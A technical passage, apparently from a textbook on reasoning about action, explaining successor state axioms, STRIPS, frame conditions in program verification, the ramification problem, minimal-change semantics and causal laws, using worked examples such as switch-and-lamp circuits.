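Having fewer axioms helps only if each one is reasonably short. Brachman and Levesque note that a successor state axiom's length is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect the fluent. If each of the robot's actions has five effects, at least 500 of the 1,000 fluents are never affected, and their axioms are just F(do(a, s)) ≡ F(s). Adding an action now requires writing one precondition axiom and extending about five existing axioms, whereas before it might have required writing 2,000 frame axioms.

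The axioms also provide a systematic way to answer questions about a plan. To find out whether a fluent is true at the end, we replace it with the right-hand side of its axiom, which refers only to the situation one step earlier, and continue until only the initial situation is left. This is called regression. Soutchanski applies it to a plan in which Bill registers for course C100, drops it, and then drops it again. A student can drop a course only while enrolled in it, so the last action requires:

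enrolled(Bill, C100, do(drop(Bill, C100), do(register(Bill, C100), S₀)))

The axiom turns this into "either the first drop was an act of registering, or Bill was enrolled before it and it was not an act of dropping". Both alternatives are false, so the plan is impossible.

Regression still takes one step per action, even when none of the actions affects the fluent. Tracking every fluent through a plan therefore takes as many inferences as it did with frame axioms. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher 1999) calls this the inferential frame problem and distinguishes it from the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms do solve. Thielscher's fluent calculus avoids the repeated inferences by updating a description of the whole state, so that unaffected facts stay in it.

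### When the derivation works

The subtitle of Reiter's paper calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)". Soutchanski explains the "sometimes" by listing restrictions, which fall under six headings:

- **Completeness.** The effect axioms for each fluent cover every condition under which an action changes it.
- **Named actions, one at a time.** Every change results from an action that has a name in the language. No two actions overlap, and the axioms do not represent how long an action takes.
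- **Determinism.** Each action has a single outcome in a given situation. Flipping a coin makes "heads" or "tails" true, and an effect of this kind fits neither premise 1 nor premise 2. When Friedman and a co-author adapted the method to nondeterministic actions, they had to abandon some of the main intuitions behind it.
- **Consistency.** No action in any situation meets both γ⁺ and γ⁻ for the same fluent. If one did, premises 1 and 2 would contradict each other.
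- **Unique names.** Different action names stand for different actions, and register(Sue, C200) is a different action from register(Bill, C200). Otherwise changing a grade might, for all the axioms imply, be the same action as dropping a course.
- **No hidden indirect effects.** Whoever writes the axioms has already worked out the indirect effects and included them in the effect axioms. Soutchanski calls this a strong assumption.

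Applying the axiom does not require complete knowledge of the initial situation. In Soutchanski's example, the records establish only that Sue is enrolled in C100 or C200. If Bill drops a course, the axiom implies that Sue is still enrolled in C100 or C200.

### STRIPS

STRIPS, the planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, relied on the same completeness assumption twenty years before Reiter wrote it down as an axiom. In the simple form that textbooks now use, a state is a set of facts, and each action has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. For a robot that moves a cup from the table to the shelf, these might be:

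| Part of the action | Contents |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The cup is on the table |
| Delete list | The cup is on the table |
| Add list | The cup is on the shelf |

If the state also includes the facts that the book is on the table and the fridge is closed, both are still in it after the update, because the program does nothing to them. In symbols, if s is the old state and s′ the new one, then:

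s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

The program removes the facts on the delete list and then puts in those on the add list. A fact f is therefore in the new state exactly when:

f ∈ add(a) ∨ (f ∈ s ∧ f ∉ delete(a))

The STRIPS update rule has the same form as a successor state axiom, with membership in the add list as γ⁺ and membership in the delete list as γ⁻. STRIPS groups the information by action, while Reiter groups it by fluent. No formula in STRIPS states that the lists are complete, but the update gives correct results only if they are.

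STRIPS is fast because leaving a fact alone takes no time. Schubert argued that proofs in classical logic could match it, contrary to what many researchers supposed. He considered a robot that can pick things up, put them down, drop them, paint them and dye them. To find out whether the robot is holding an object at a given point in a plan, his procedure looks up the most recent entry about holding that object and assumes it is still correct. Given closure axioms for "holding", he proved that this shortcut never yields a conclusion that the axioms don't support. With suitable indexing, the lookup takes the same time however long the plan is. The strategy, which he called "letting sleeping dogs lie", is therefore valid deduction when the list of causes is complete.

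### Programs that change nothing else

Programmers encounter the frame problem when they specify what a procedure does. A common style of specification has a precondition, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. For a procedure that deposits money in a bank account, the postcondition might be that the balance has gone up by the amount deposited, but a procedure that also emptied every other account would satisfy this postcondition.

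In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter argued that many specifications are long and clumsy because they lack a way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else". They found this problem particularly acute in object-oriented programs, where one type of object can inherit procedures from another and add its own data. Whoever specified the original procedure could not have listed that data among the things it leaves unchanged. To solve the problem, they proposed explanation closure axioms.

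Many verification tools now use a "modifies" clause for this purpose. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the heading of the deposit procedure could be:

```
method Deposit(a: Account, n: nat)
  modifies a
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) + n
```

The "ensures" line is an effect axiom. The "modifies" line acts as a closure axiom, since it implies that of the objects that existed before the call, only account a can have changed. Code that calls Deposit on one account can therefore rely on the balance of every other account staying the same.

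Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, achieves a similar result with a rule of inference. The expression {P} C {Q} means that if P is true of some part of memory, then command C can run using only that part and any memory it newly allocates, and Q will be true if it finishes. The frame rule is:

From {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The star means that the two descriptions are true of separate parts of memory. R can describe anything at all in the rest of memory, provided that C doesn't assign to any program variable mentioned in R. Suppose the cells at addresses x and y both contain 3, and a command writes 5 to x. Writing x ↦ 3 for "the cell at address x contains 3", we have:

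{x ↦ 3} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5}

Taking y ↦ 3 as R, the frame rule gives:

{x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 3}

This inference would be invalid with an ordinary "and" in place of the star, because x and y might be two names for the same address, in which case writing 5 to x would also change the contents of y. The star rules this out, much as unique names axioms rule out two names for the same action.

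In both cases a tool can check that the list of causes is complete. Dafny's verifier examines every assignment and procedure call in `Deposit`, and rejects the procedure if it might change an existing object other than `a`. This works because the program text contains every instruction that will run and the language definition determines what each one can change, whereas no text lists everything that will happen in a kitchen.

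Even for programs, the guarantee depends on the hardware behaving as the language definition requires. In some memory chips, reading the same rows very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer that "modifies" clauses don't account for.

### Every cause on the list

Reiter's axioms, the lists in STRIPS, "modifies" clauses and the frame rule all depend on one premise: for each fluent, the stated causes include everything that can change it. In the notation of the situation calculus:

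¬(F(do(a, s)) ≡ F(s)) → γ⁺(a, s) ∨ γ⁻(a, s)

If the value of F differs before and after action a, then a met one of the listed conditions. To use this premise for prediction, we also need to know which actions took place. We can't infer from a list of everything that can move a cup whether somebody moved it while the robot was in another room. Schubert therefore confined his method to predictable worlds "free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes", in which known agents cause everything of interest.

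The premise doesn't require full knowledge of what each action does. In Schubert's test case, a robot faces two adjacent windows, and whether going to the first also puts it next to the second depends on where it stops. A STRIPS operator must put "next to the second window" on its add list or its delete list, or leave it unchanged, and any of these may be wrong.

A closure axiom can list every possible cause of a change without specifying exactly when each one works, whereas a successor state axiom needs those exact conditions too. Schubert's closure axiom implies that the robot comes to be next to an object only by going next to something that is not remote from that object. When the robot goes next to the first window, it is still not next to a door on the far side of the room, because the door is remote from that window. The second window isn't known to be remote from the first, so the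 robot may or may not now be next to it, and Schubert's procedure marks the old answer as questionable instead of carrying it forward.

People often say such methods make a closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not stated or derivable as false. The assumption can apply to facts or to causes. Reiter's inference from the airline schedule applies it to facts, and so does the simple form of STRIPS, which counts any fact missing from the state as false. Successor state axioms don't require this assumption about facts, as Sue's uncertain enrolment showed. According to Belle (2012), applications that predict the results of actions often assume a closed world anyway, partly to keep the computation manageable, and this limits their scope.

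Applied to causes, the closed-world assumption means that an action doesn't change a fluent unless a known law implies that it does. Reiter's method uses this assumption at one step, when we generate the closure axioms from the effect axioms. Schubert preferred not to rely on it as a general rule. He wanted each closure axiom to be a separate claim about the domain that its author had reason to believe. No general procedure could have produced his axiom about the windows from the effect axioms. With either approach, we can't tell from the finished axioms whether they list every cause. If expulsion is missing from an axiom for "enrolled", the author may have overlooked it, or the university may never expel anybody.

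The premise is easier to justify where people write the rules themselves. In their 2026 work on contracts, Kalala and colleagues use successor state axioms for legal obligations. In their running example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to get it locked again. They represent obligations with a fluent that relates each situation to the situations in which everything obligatory has been done. Something is obligatory if it is true in all of those situations. Under its successor state axiom, this fluent keeps its value unless certain actions change it, so an obligation continues until something explicitly ends it.

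A complete list of causes suits a contract because the parties can agree on what creates an obligation and what discharges it, and their agreement largely makes the list complete. But a court may declare the contract void, which ends the obligations whether or not the contract mentions that possibility.

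## State constraints and minimal change

Successor state axioms are reliable only if their author has already worked out every indirect effect of every action. The ramification problem is how to have a program instead derive all of an action's indirect effects, and no others, from its direct effects and general laws about the domain.

Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, divides the ramification problem into two tasks. A program has to suspend inertia for the fluents that change indirectly while keeping it for all the rest. It also has to reject changes that would satisfy the state constraints but would never happen.

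Indirect effects can have further effects. In Thielscher's example, someone flips a switch and a lamp goes out. Someone else then walks into a chair in the dark, and the chair falls into a television, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. As a rough guide, Thielscher suggests that one step should include whatever happens before anybody can intervene. If somebody could catch the chair, its fall into the television belongs to a later step.

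Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith offered a solution to the ramification problem in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), where they described the problem as being that it is unreasonable always to specify every consequence of an action. In *Reasoning About Action II*, they credit the name to J. J. Finger's Stanford thesis, *Exploiting Constraints in Design Synthesis* (1987). Thielscher objects that the thesis was about something else, since Finger used "ramifications" to mean the logical consequences of a planner's goals, which can narrow the planner's search. On Thielscher's account, Ginsberg and Smith borrowed the word and gave it its present meaning. Strass and Thielscher, in *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles*, add that the problem follows from solving the frame problem, because a program that changes only what an action's description mentions can end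 up in a state that violates the laws of the domain.

### Writing indirect effects into actions

Adding the indirect effects to each action's description is impractical, partly because they depend on context. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both closed. Closing switch 1 then turns on the lamp only if switch 2 is closed. A STRIPS-style description gives each version of an action a fixed list of effects, so closing switch 1 needs two versions. Thielscher extends the example to a master switch that serves n lamps, each with its own switch. Flipping the master switch then needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ versions, or 2,048 for ten lamps.

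Much of that growth comes from the format. If we write separate effect axioms for each lamp, we need only two per lamp, one for turning it on and one for turning it off. But we still have to trace chains of effects. Suppose one of the lamps shines on a sensor that opens a door, and the open door lets the cat out. Every action that can turn on that lamp now needs an axiom about the cat, with conditions for each link in the chain. According to Ginsberg and Smith, the number of potential indirect effects grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain.

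When we add a law, we also have to rewrite the descriptions of existing actions. When a robot moves a bookcase, everything on the shelves moves with it, and the bookcase may cover a heating duct or hide a picture. If somebody hangs another picture, we have to revise the descriptions of moving the bookcase and of moving any other object large enough to hide the picture. In the worst case, Thielscher notes, adding one law means redefining every action in the domain.

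### The smallest repair

Ginsberg and Smith proposed stating each dependency once, as a state constraint, which is a formula that must be true in every possible state. An action's description then needs to include only its direct effects. If these would violate a constraint, we find the indirect effects by making the smallest further change that satisfies all the constraints.

The possible worlds approach works on a list of facts. We add the direct effects to the list, keep the constraints, and keep as many of the other facts as we can without contradiction. For example, a room contains a television on a shelf, a table, a picture that anything on the table would hide, and two air ducts in the floor. A plant is on duct 2. Anything on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked.

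To predict what happens when a robot moves the television to the table, the program searches for proofs that the television is not on the table. One proof uses the fact that the television is on the shelf, since an object can be in only one place. Another uses the fact that the picture is visible, since a television on the table would hide it. The program removes one premise from each proof, in this case those two facts, and the predicted result is that the television is on the table and the picture is hidden.

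Moving the television to duct 1 either makes the room stuffy or causes the ventilation to blow the plant off duct 2. Because the plant's weight is unknown, Ginsberg and Smith keep only the facts common to both outcomes.

In *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, Winslett (1988) showed that such predictions depend on which facts someone happened to write down. In Winslett's version, a newspaper is on duct 2 in Aunt Agatha's room, and a robot moves the television from the floor to duct 1. If the list of facts includes "the room is not stuffy", there are again two possible outcomes, either the room becomes stuffy or the newspaper flies off the duct. If the list omits that fact, the only outcome is a stuffy room, even though the omitted fact follows from the others.

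The method can also produce false conclusions. Suppose Agatha asks the robot to put the television on either duct, then to put it on duct 1, and finally to take it off duct 1. The first request adds the statement "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2" to the list, and neither later request contradicts it. The method therefore implies that the television is on duct 2, when it could be anywhere except duct 1.

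Winslett's solution, the possible models approach, compares states instead of lists of facts. Let S be the state before the action, and let Diff(S, T) be the set of fluents that have different values in S and T. Then T is a possible result of the action if it meets two conditions:

1. The direct effects and all the state constraints are true in T.
2. No other state T′ that meets condition 1 has Diff(S, T′) ⊊ Diff(S, T).

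The symbol ⊊ means "is a proper subset of". If we don't know the starting state, we apply the definition to every possible starting state and collect all the results.

As in circumscription, one set of changes is smaller than another if it is a proper subset of it. Counting changes instead would make the prediction depend on our vocabulary. If Agatha's room becomes stuffy, four fluents change: the television is no longer on the floor, it is on duct 1, duct 1 is blocked, and the room is stuffy. If the newspaper flies off, six fluents change, two of them because the newspaper moves. Counting would therefore predict a stuffy room just because stuffiness takes one fluent to describe and a change of place takes two. Neither set of changes contains the other, so Winslett's definition allows both outcomes. Winslett acknowledged that the approach no longer depends on how we phrase the facts but still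 depends on the choice of language.

### The two-switch lamp

The lamp with two switches is a harder test, because here we know which outcome is right. Let sw1 and sw2 mean that switches 1 and 2 are closed. The constraint is:

light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2

At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. Someone closes switch 1. There are four states in which switch 1 is closed:

| Switch 2 | Light | Satisfies the constraint? | Fluents that have changed |
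|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Off | No | sw1 |
| Closed | On | Yes | sw1, light |
| Open | Off | Yes | sw1, sw2 |
| Open | On | No | sw1, sw2, light |

Two states satisfy the constraint, and neither set of changes contains the other, so both are possible results. The light comes on in one, while in the other switch 2 springs open and the light stays off. We therefore can't conclude that closing the switch turns on the light, just as minimizing abnormality in the Yale shooting problem didn't settle whether Fred dies.

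The trouble is that the constraint has no direction. It implies both of these formulas:

sw1 ∧ sw2 → light

sw1 ∧ ¬light → ¬sw2

Both formulas are true in every possible state, and the second is useful for diagnosis. If we see that switch 1 is closed and the light is off, we can infer that switch 2 is open. That doesn't mean closing switch 1 will open switch 2. Thielscher describes the second formula as containing evidential information, which is misleading if we use it to predict effects.

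McCain and Turner proved in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* that Winslett's definition is equivalent to a condition that makes the error easier to see. Under this condition, a state is a possible result exactly when it consists of the values that follow from the direct effects, the constraints and whatever stayed the same. In the unwanted result, the light stayed off and switch 1 is now closed, so the constraint implies that switch 2 is open. The definition requires only that the premises imply a change, not that anything causes it. The usual remedy is to use causal laws, which specify the direction of causation.

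Practical systems have the same difficulty. McIlraith (1997), in *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, considers part of a power plant in which a pump fills a vessel with water. Water enters the vessel if the pump is on and the pump and its power supply are working normally. When somebody turns on the pump, minimal change allows three results: water enters, the power supply fails, or the pump fails. A program that accepted all three would suspect a fault every time somebody turned on the pump, so it would be of little use for diagnosis.

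### Ranking the fluents

One repair is to rank the fluents by how reluctant we are to change them. In the simplest version, some fluents are primary and the rest are secondary. One state is closer to the starting state than another if the primary fluents it changes are a proper subset of those the other changes. If both change the same primary fluents, we compare the secondary ones in the same way.

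For the lamp, we make the switches primary and the light secondary. The expected result changes one primary fluent, sw1, while the unwanted result changes both sw1 and sw2. The expected result is therefore closer to the initial state and is now the only possible result.

Rankings also help in Aunt Agatha's room. In one example, the television and the bird cage are on the two ducts, and the robot moves the television to the floor. The plain definition gives six results. In five of them, another object also moves; for example, a magazine moves onto the empty duct. Winslett showed that only the expected result remains if we prefer to keep objects where they are.

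Ranking fails once a circuit can move its own switches. Thielscher adds a third switch and a relay, a device that forces switch 2 open when current flows through it. Switch 1 now has two positions. When it is up, sw1 is true and it connects the lamp's circuit. When it is down, sw1 is false and it connects the relay's circuit. The constraints are:

light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2

relay ≡ ¬sw1 ∧ sw3

relay → ¬sw2

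At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and the relay and light are off. Someone closes switch 3. This should activate the relay, which should open switch 2. But three states satisfy the constraints:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Relay | Light | Changes besides sw3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Open | On | Off | sw2, relay |
| Up | Closed | Off | On | sw1, light |
| Up | Open | Off | Off | sw1, sw2 |

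All three rows are minimal without a ranking. If the switches are primary, the bottom row is no longer minimal because it changes both sw1 and sw2. The other two rows each change one of these switches, so the ranking allows both, including the one in which switch 1 jumps up by itself and turns on the light. Thielscher's *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* describes an earlier circuit in which the unwanted alternative is that switch 3 opens by itself.

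Switch 2 doesn't fit either category, because the relay controls it and it controls the light. We could add a third category, with switch 1 at the top, switch 2 and the relay in the middle, and the light at the bottom. This gives the right answer here. Thielscher objects that this division puts similar switches in different categories, and that choosing the categories requires us to analyse the circuit's indirect effects in advance, which is the work the program was supposed to do.

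No number of categories is enough if we also add a mirror image of the relay, which forces switch 1 down when switch 2 is open and a fourth switch is closed. To predict the light correctly, we have to rank both switches above it. The original relay also requires us to rank switch 1 above switch 2, but the new relay requires the reverse.

Minimal change can also rule out an outcome that could happen. Thielscher rewires the relay so that it is active when switches 1 and 3 are both closed, and adds a light detector that stays on once it registers any light. Switches 2 and 3 are closed at the start, and someone closes switch 1. Current can now reach both the lamp and the relay, and the relay opens switch 2. The light is off at the end, but it may have flashed first and triggered the detector. Minimal change rules out the state with the detector on because it includes every change in the state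 with the detector off, plus one more. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, point out that the outcome depends on how quickly the lamp and relay respond and how sensitive the detector is. The domain description includes none of this, so a careful prediction should allow both outcomes.

### Indirect effect or obstacle?

So far, we have assumed that an action succeeds and that the rest of the world adjusts to it. Sometimes a constraint means instead that the action is impossible. Suppose that a turkey can walk only if it is alive:

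walking → alive

If someone shoots a walking turkey, the direct effect is that it dies, and the smallest repair is that it also stops walking, which is correct. If someone entices a dead turkey to walk, the direct effect is that it walks, and the smallest repair is that it comes back to life. The correct conclusion is that nobody can entice a dead turkey to walk.

The form of a constraint doesn't determine whether it gives an action an indirect effect or makes the action impossible. McCain and Turner discuss an example by Lin and Reiter in which an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. Block 2 is yellow, and someone wants to paint block 1 yellow. The constraint is ¬(yellow1 ∧ yellow2), and the smallest change that satisfies it after the painting is for block 2 to change colour. In the intended reading, the decree makes the painting impossible. Thielscher has an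 example with a constraint of the same form, ¬(sw1 ∧ sw2), in which a spring connects two switches so that closing one opens the other.

Ginsberg and Smith had recognised this ambiguity in the 1980s. An engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, so if a car has a potato in its tailpipe, turning the key might either fail to start the car or blow out the potato. A potato in one of the space shuttle's nozzles would surely not prevent a launch. The constraint alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

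They therefore asked the author of the domain description to list, for each action, the constraints that can block it. The program first works out the result as if those constraints didn't exist. If the result violates any of them, the action is impossible. For moving a block, the listed constraint is that two blocks can't be in the same place. Here is how the method handles four cases:

- Block C is on top of block B, and a robot tries to put block A there. Ignoring the constraint, A and C end up in the same place, so the move is impossible.
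- A rod connects A to B, and the robot moves A to where B is. The rod pushes B along to the next position, so the two blocks don't coincide and the move succeeds.
- The blocks are connected in the same way, but C is in the next position. B would end up in the same place as C, so the move is impossible.
- A pulley connects A and B so that each moves towards the other. If the robot moves A halfway to B, B arrives at the same point, so the move is impossible even though the point was empty.

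In the last three cases, whether the move is possible depends on its indirect effects. A simple precondition that the destination must be empty would wrongly forbid the move with the rod and wrongly allow the one with the pulley.

A person still has to sort the constraints. McIlraith knew of no provably correct way to automate this, and offered rules of thumb. Constraints in the form of implications usually describe effects, while those that rule out several things being true together usually describe obstacles. The spring is an exception to the second rule, and the walking turkey shows that one implication can describe both an effect and an obstacle.

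The two kinds of constraint can also interact. Vo and Foo discuss an example by Doherty and Kvarnström in which a passenger puts a gun in a pocket at home and then goes to the airport. The journey indirectly brings the gun to the gate, which makes it impossible to board the plane. Trying to board then indirectly causes the passenger's arrest.

### The cost of finding the smallest change

Even where minimal change gives the right answer, that answer can be hard to compute. In *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, Eiter and Gottlob (1992) studied how hard it is to decide whether a statement is certain to be true after an action, for several methods of updating a set of formulas. They proved that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete for Winslett's method, and *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) restates the result.

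The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. An example is whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class co-NP contains the problems for which we can quickly check a counterexample, such as whether *every* possible timetable has a clash. One timetable without a clash proves that the answer is no.

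We can also show that the light might not come on by giving a counterexample, which consists of a possible starting state and a result in which the light is off. Checking that the result satisfies the constraints is quick, but we also have to check that it is minimal, meaning that no permitted state results from only some of the same changes. If 20 fluents have changed, there are 1,048,575 smaller sets of changes to rule out, and no known method avoids a long search in every case. Checking even one counterexample is therefore a co-NP problem.

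Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems whose counterexamples we could check quickly with a device that answered any NP question in one step. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Even with this device, we would have to search for a counterexample among all the possible results.

The question is easier if all the formulas consist of Horn clauses, which are rules with at most one conclusion, such as "if both switches are closed, then the light is on". It is then co-NP-complete and still has no known fast method. The constraint for the two-switch lamp consists of Horn clauses. *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* describes Eiter and Gottlob's only positive result, which is that the problem takes polynomial time if the formulas are Horn and the update stays below a fixed size.

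That exception is of limited use for predicting the effects of actions, because the constraints have to be true after the action and so are part of the update along with the direct effects. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) sets up planning this way and describes the resulting problem as computationally very hard. A household robot may need hundreds of constraints, so its updates would be large even for an action as simple as closing a switch.

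## Causal laws for indirect effects

Minimal change allows switch 2 of the two-switch lamp to spring open because the constraint light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2 doesn't specify what causes what. Closing both switches turns the lamp on, but the lamp being off doesn't cause a switch to open.

Strass and Thielscher report that Fangzhen Lin, McCain and Turner, and Thielscher independently concluded that a program also needs to know the direction of causation. Each proposed using causal laws, which state that one condition brings about another. Their proposals differ in how they work out the combined result of several laws.

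### Every change needs a cause

McCain and Turner define an indirect effect as a change that an action causes, where earlier definitions had required only that the action imply the change. They write a causal law as φ ⇒ ψ and use it as a rule of inference. Once we have derived φ, we may derive ψ, but we may not reason backward from ¬ψ to ¬φ. For the lamp, three laws are enough:

sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light

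¬sw1 ⇒ ¬light

¬sw2 ⇒ ¬light

Let S be the state before an action, E the action's direct effects, and S′ a candidate for the state afterwards. Both states give a value to every fluent, so S ∩ S′ contains exactly the values that stayed the same. The candidate is a possible next state if:

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

L stands for any fluent or its negation, and ⊢_C means "we can derive, using ordinary logic and the causal laws C". To test a candidate, we take the values that did not change, add the direct effects, and apply the laws until nothing new follows. The candidate passes if the result is exactly S′. Unchanged values need no explanation because of inertia, but every changed value must be a direct effect or follow from the laws.

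S′ appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to propose a state before we can test it, much as Reiter tested a complete set of beliefs against his defaults. In the lamp example, switch 1 is open at the start, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. The direct effect is sw1, meaning that switch 1 is closed, and only four candidate states satisfy it.

| Candidate S′ | Values that did not change | What we can derive after adding sw1 | Verdict |
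|---|---|---|---|
| sw1, sw2, light | sw2 | sw1, sw2, light | Passes |
| sw1, ¬sw2, ¬light | ¬light | sw1, ¬light | Fails, because nothing opens switch 2 |
| sw1, sw2, ¬light | sw2, ¬light | Both light and ¬light | Fails, because of the contradiction |
| sw1, ¬sw2, light | None | sw1 | Fails, because nothing opens switch 2 or turns on the light |

With the causal law sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light, only the intended result passes the test. The state in which switch 2 springs open fails because we can derive only sw1 and ¬light. Under the constraint, those premises also implied that switch 2 was open, but we can use the causal law only from left to right.

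Thielscher proves that the condition still minimizes change, even though the definition never compares states. Suppose two states satisfy the condition, and the first keeps every old value that the second keeps, plus at least one more. The first state's derivation then starts from more premises, so it yields everything that the second's does. The first state therefore contains the second. But each state already has a value for every fluent, so the two must be identical, which contradicts the assumption that the first keeps more old values.

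An example that McCain and Turner adapt from Brewka and Hertzberg shows the effect of requiring a cause for each change. Brewka and Hertzberg also used causal laws, but only to adjust which changes count as minimal. In the example, an action puts either water or wine on the table. Water is always available, but there is no wine in the house, and a law rules out wine on the table when the household has none. Brewka and Hertzberg's method allows the result where water is on the table, but also one where wine is on the table and the household has somehow acquired some. McCain and Turner's condition allows only the water, because serving a drink doesn't cause the household to have wine.

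### When no next state exists

State constraints also left it unclear whether an action had an indirect effect or was impossible. For the turkey that can walk only if it is alive, a single causal law now gives the right answer in both cases:

¬alive ⇒ ¬walking

If someone shoots a walking turkey, the direct effect is ¬alive, and the law adds ¬walking. If someone tries to entice a dead turkey to walk, the direct effect is walking, and there are two possible resulting states. In the first, the turkey comes back to life and walks. No old values remain, so we can derive that it is walking but not that it is alive. In the second, the turkey walks while dead, and the law yields a contradiction. Both fail, so the action is impossible. McCain and Turner's general principle is that nobody can perform an action if performing it would imply a change that it doesn't cause.

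The emperor's decree that at most one of two blocks may be yellow has no natural direction, and here the author of the domain description has to choose between two laws:

True ⇒ ¬(yellow1 ∧ yellow2)

yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ False

Suppose block 2 is yellow and someone paints block 1 yellow. Under the law that starts with "True", we can always derive that the blocks aren't both yellow, so block 2 changes colour. Under the law that ends with "False", two yellow blocks are a contradiction and nothing causes block 2 to change, so the painting is impossible. Ginsberg and Smith needed a separate list of blocking constraints for each action to distinguish these cases, whereas here the distinction is part of the law.

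McCain and Turner also proved that writing every constraint as True ⇒ φ gives exactly the same results as Winslett's possible models approach. Minimal change is therefore the special case in which no law has a causal direction.

### Lin's "Caused" predicate

In *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, Lin (1995) kept to the situation calculus and ordinary implications but added a predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something unspecified causes fluent p to have truth value v in situation s. The predicate can express direct effects, such as loading a gun causing it to be loaded, and indirect ones, such as a switch's being up causing a lamp to be on.

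His best-known example is a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens the lid when both latches are up:

holds(up1, s) ∧ holds(up2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Because this is an ordinary implication, we can reverse it. If nothing causes the suitcase to be open, then at least one latch is down. This does no harm, because the reversed formula doesn't provide a *cause* for a latch to go down, and in Lin's theory a fluent changes only if something causes it to. If neither Caused(p, true, do(a, s)) nor Caused(p, false, do(a, s)) is true, then p has the same value after action a as before:

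holds(p, do(a, s)) ≡ holds(p, s)

Two more axioms ensure that anything caused to be true is true and anything caused to be false is false. We then use circumscription to make Caused true only where the axioms require it.

Suppose latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is closed, and someone lifts latch 2. Nothing causes latch 1 to change, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, so the suitcase opens. It could stay closed only if latch 1 dropped, and the axioms give no cause for that. Unlike the lamp, the suitcase has no law for the opposite change, so if someone presses a latch down while the lid is open, the lid stays open.

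Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, describes a program that works out indirect effects and builds them into Reiter's successor state axioms. The user supplies the direct effects and the causal laws. For the action of lifting latch 2, and with "before" and "after" marking values before and after the action, the program would first write:

after(up2) ≡ True

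after(up1) ≡ before(up1)

after(open) ≡ (after(up1) ∧ after(up2)) ∨ before(open)

The formula for "open" isn't yet a successor state axiom, since its right-hand side refers to the new situation. Substituting the other two formulas into it gives:

after(open) ≡ before(up1) ∨ before(open)

After someone lifts latch 2, the suitcase is open if latch 1 was already up or the suitcase was already open. The program produces an axiom like this for every action and fluent. It also produces add and delete lists for STRIPS-like planners.

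Lin's motivating example is a large C program in which many pointers may refer to the same location in memory. Listing every pointer whose value changes when the program writes through one of them is very hard, but the law behind those changes is simply that pointers to the same location have the same value. Another of Lin's laws, for deliveries, states that a package in a truck is wherever the truck is. The same law applies to the spoon in the cup. Inertia implies that the spoon is still in the cup after the robot picks the cup up, and the law then implies that the spoon is wherever the cup is. A law that nothing is in two places at once implies that the spoon is no longer in the cupboard. Lin's program needs a finite list of the objects of each type to use such laws, because it writes out every law for every combination of objects before it starts.

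### One effect after another

Thielscher's method computes the next state step by step. A causal relationship has three parts:

sw1 causes light if sw2

It means that if switch 1 has just closed, and switch 2 is closed at that point, then the light comes on. As Thielscher first described the method, it treats the state after the direct effects as a rough draft and corrects it:

1. Make the direct effects true, and start a list of effects with them.
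2. Choose any relationship whose cause is on the list, whose condition is true in the current state, and whose effect is not yet true. Make the effect true and add it to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 as needed. Any state reached in this way that satisfies all the constraints is a possible next state.

The circuit with a relay, which defeated the ranking of fluents, takes two corrections. Switch 1 is down and switch 2 is closed when someone closes switch 3:

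| Relationship applied | Switch 2 | Relay | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Closed | Off | Off |
| sw3 causes relay if ¬sw1 | Closed | On | Off |
| relay causes ¬sw2 | Open | On | Off |

Only one relationship applies at each step, so this is the only result, and switch 1 never moves up by itself. Switch 2, which fitted neither category in the ranking, is an effect in one relationship and a cause in another.

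The list of effects is necessary because the same draft can require different corrections. In the example of the two switches connected by a spring, closing either switch while the other is closed leads to the same draft, in which both are closed. The switch that was already closed should then spring open, and only the list shows which switch was just closed.

Nobody has to write all the relationships by hand. Thielscher generates them from the state constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which others. The constraint for the lamp is equivalent to three clauses:

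¬sw1 ∨ ¬sw2 ∨ light

sw1 ∨ ¬light

sw2 ∨ ¬light

If an action makes a clause false, some part of the clause has just changed, and changing another part will make the clause true again. Pairing each part with every other part of the same clause gives ten possible relationships, including the unwanted one in which closing switch 1 opens switch 2. If the only listed influences are those of each switch on the light, four relationships remain, two for turning the light on and two for turning it off.

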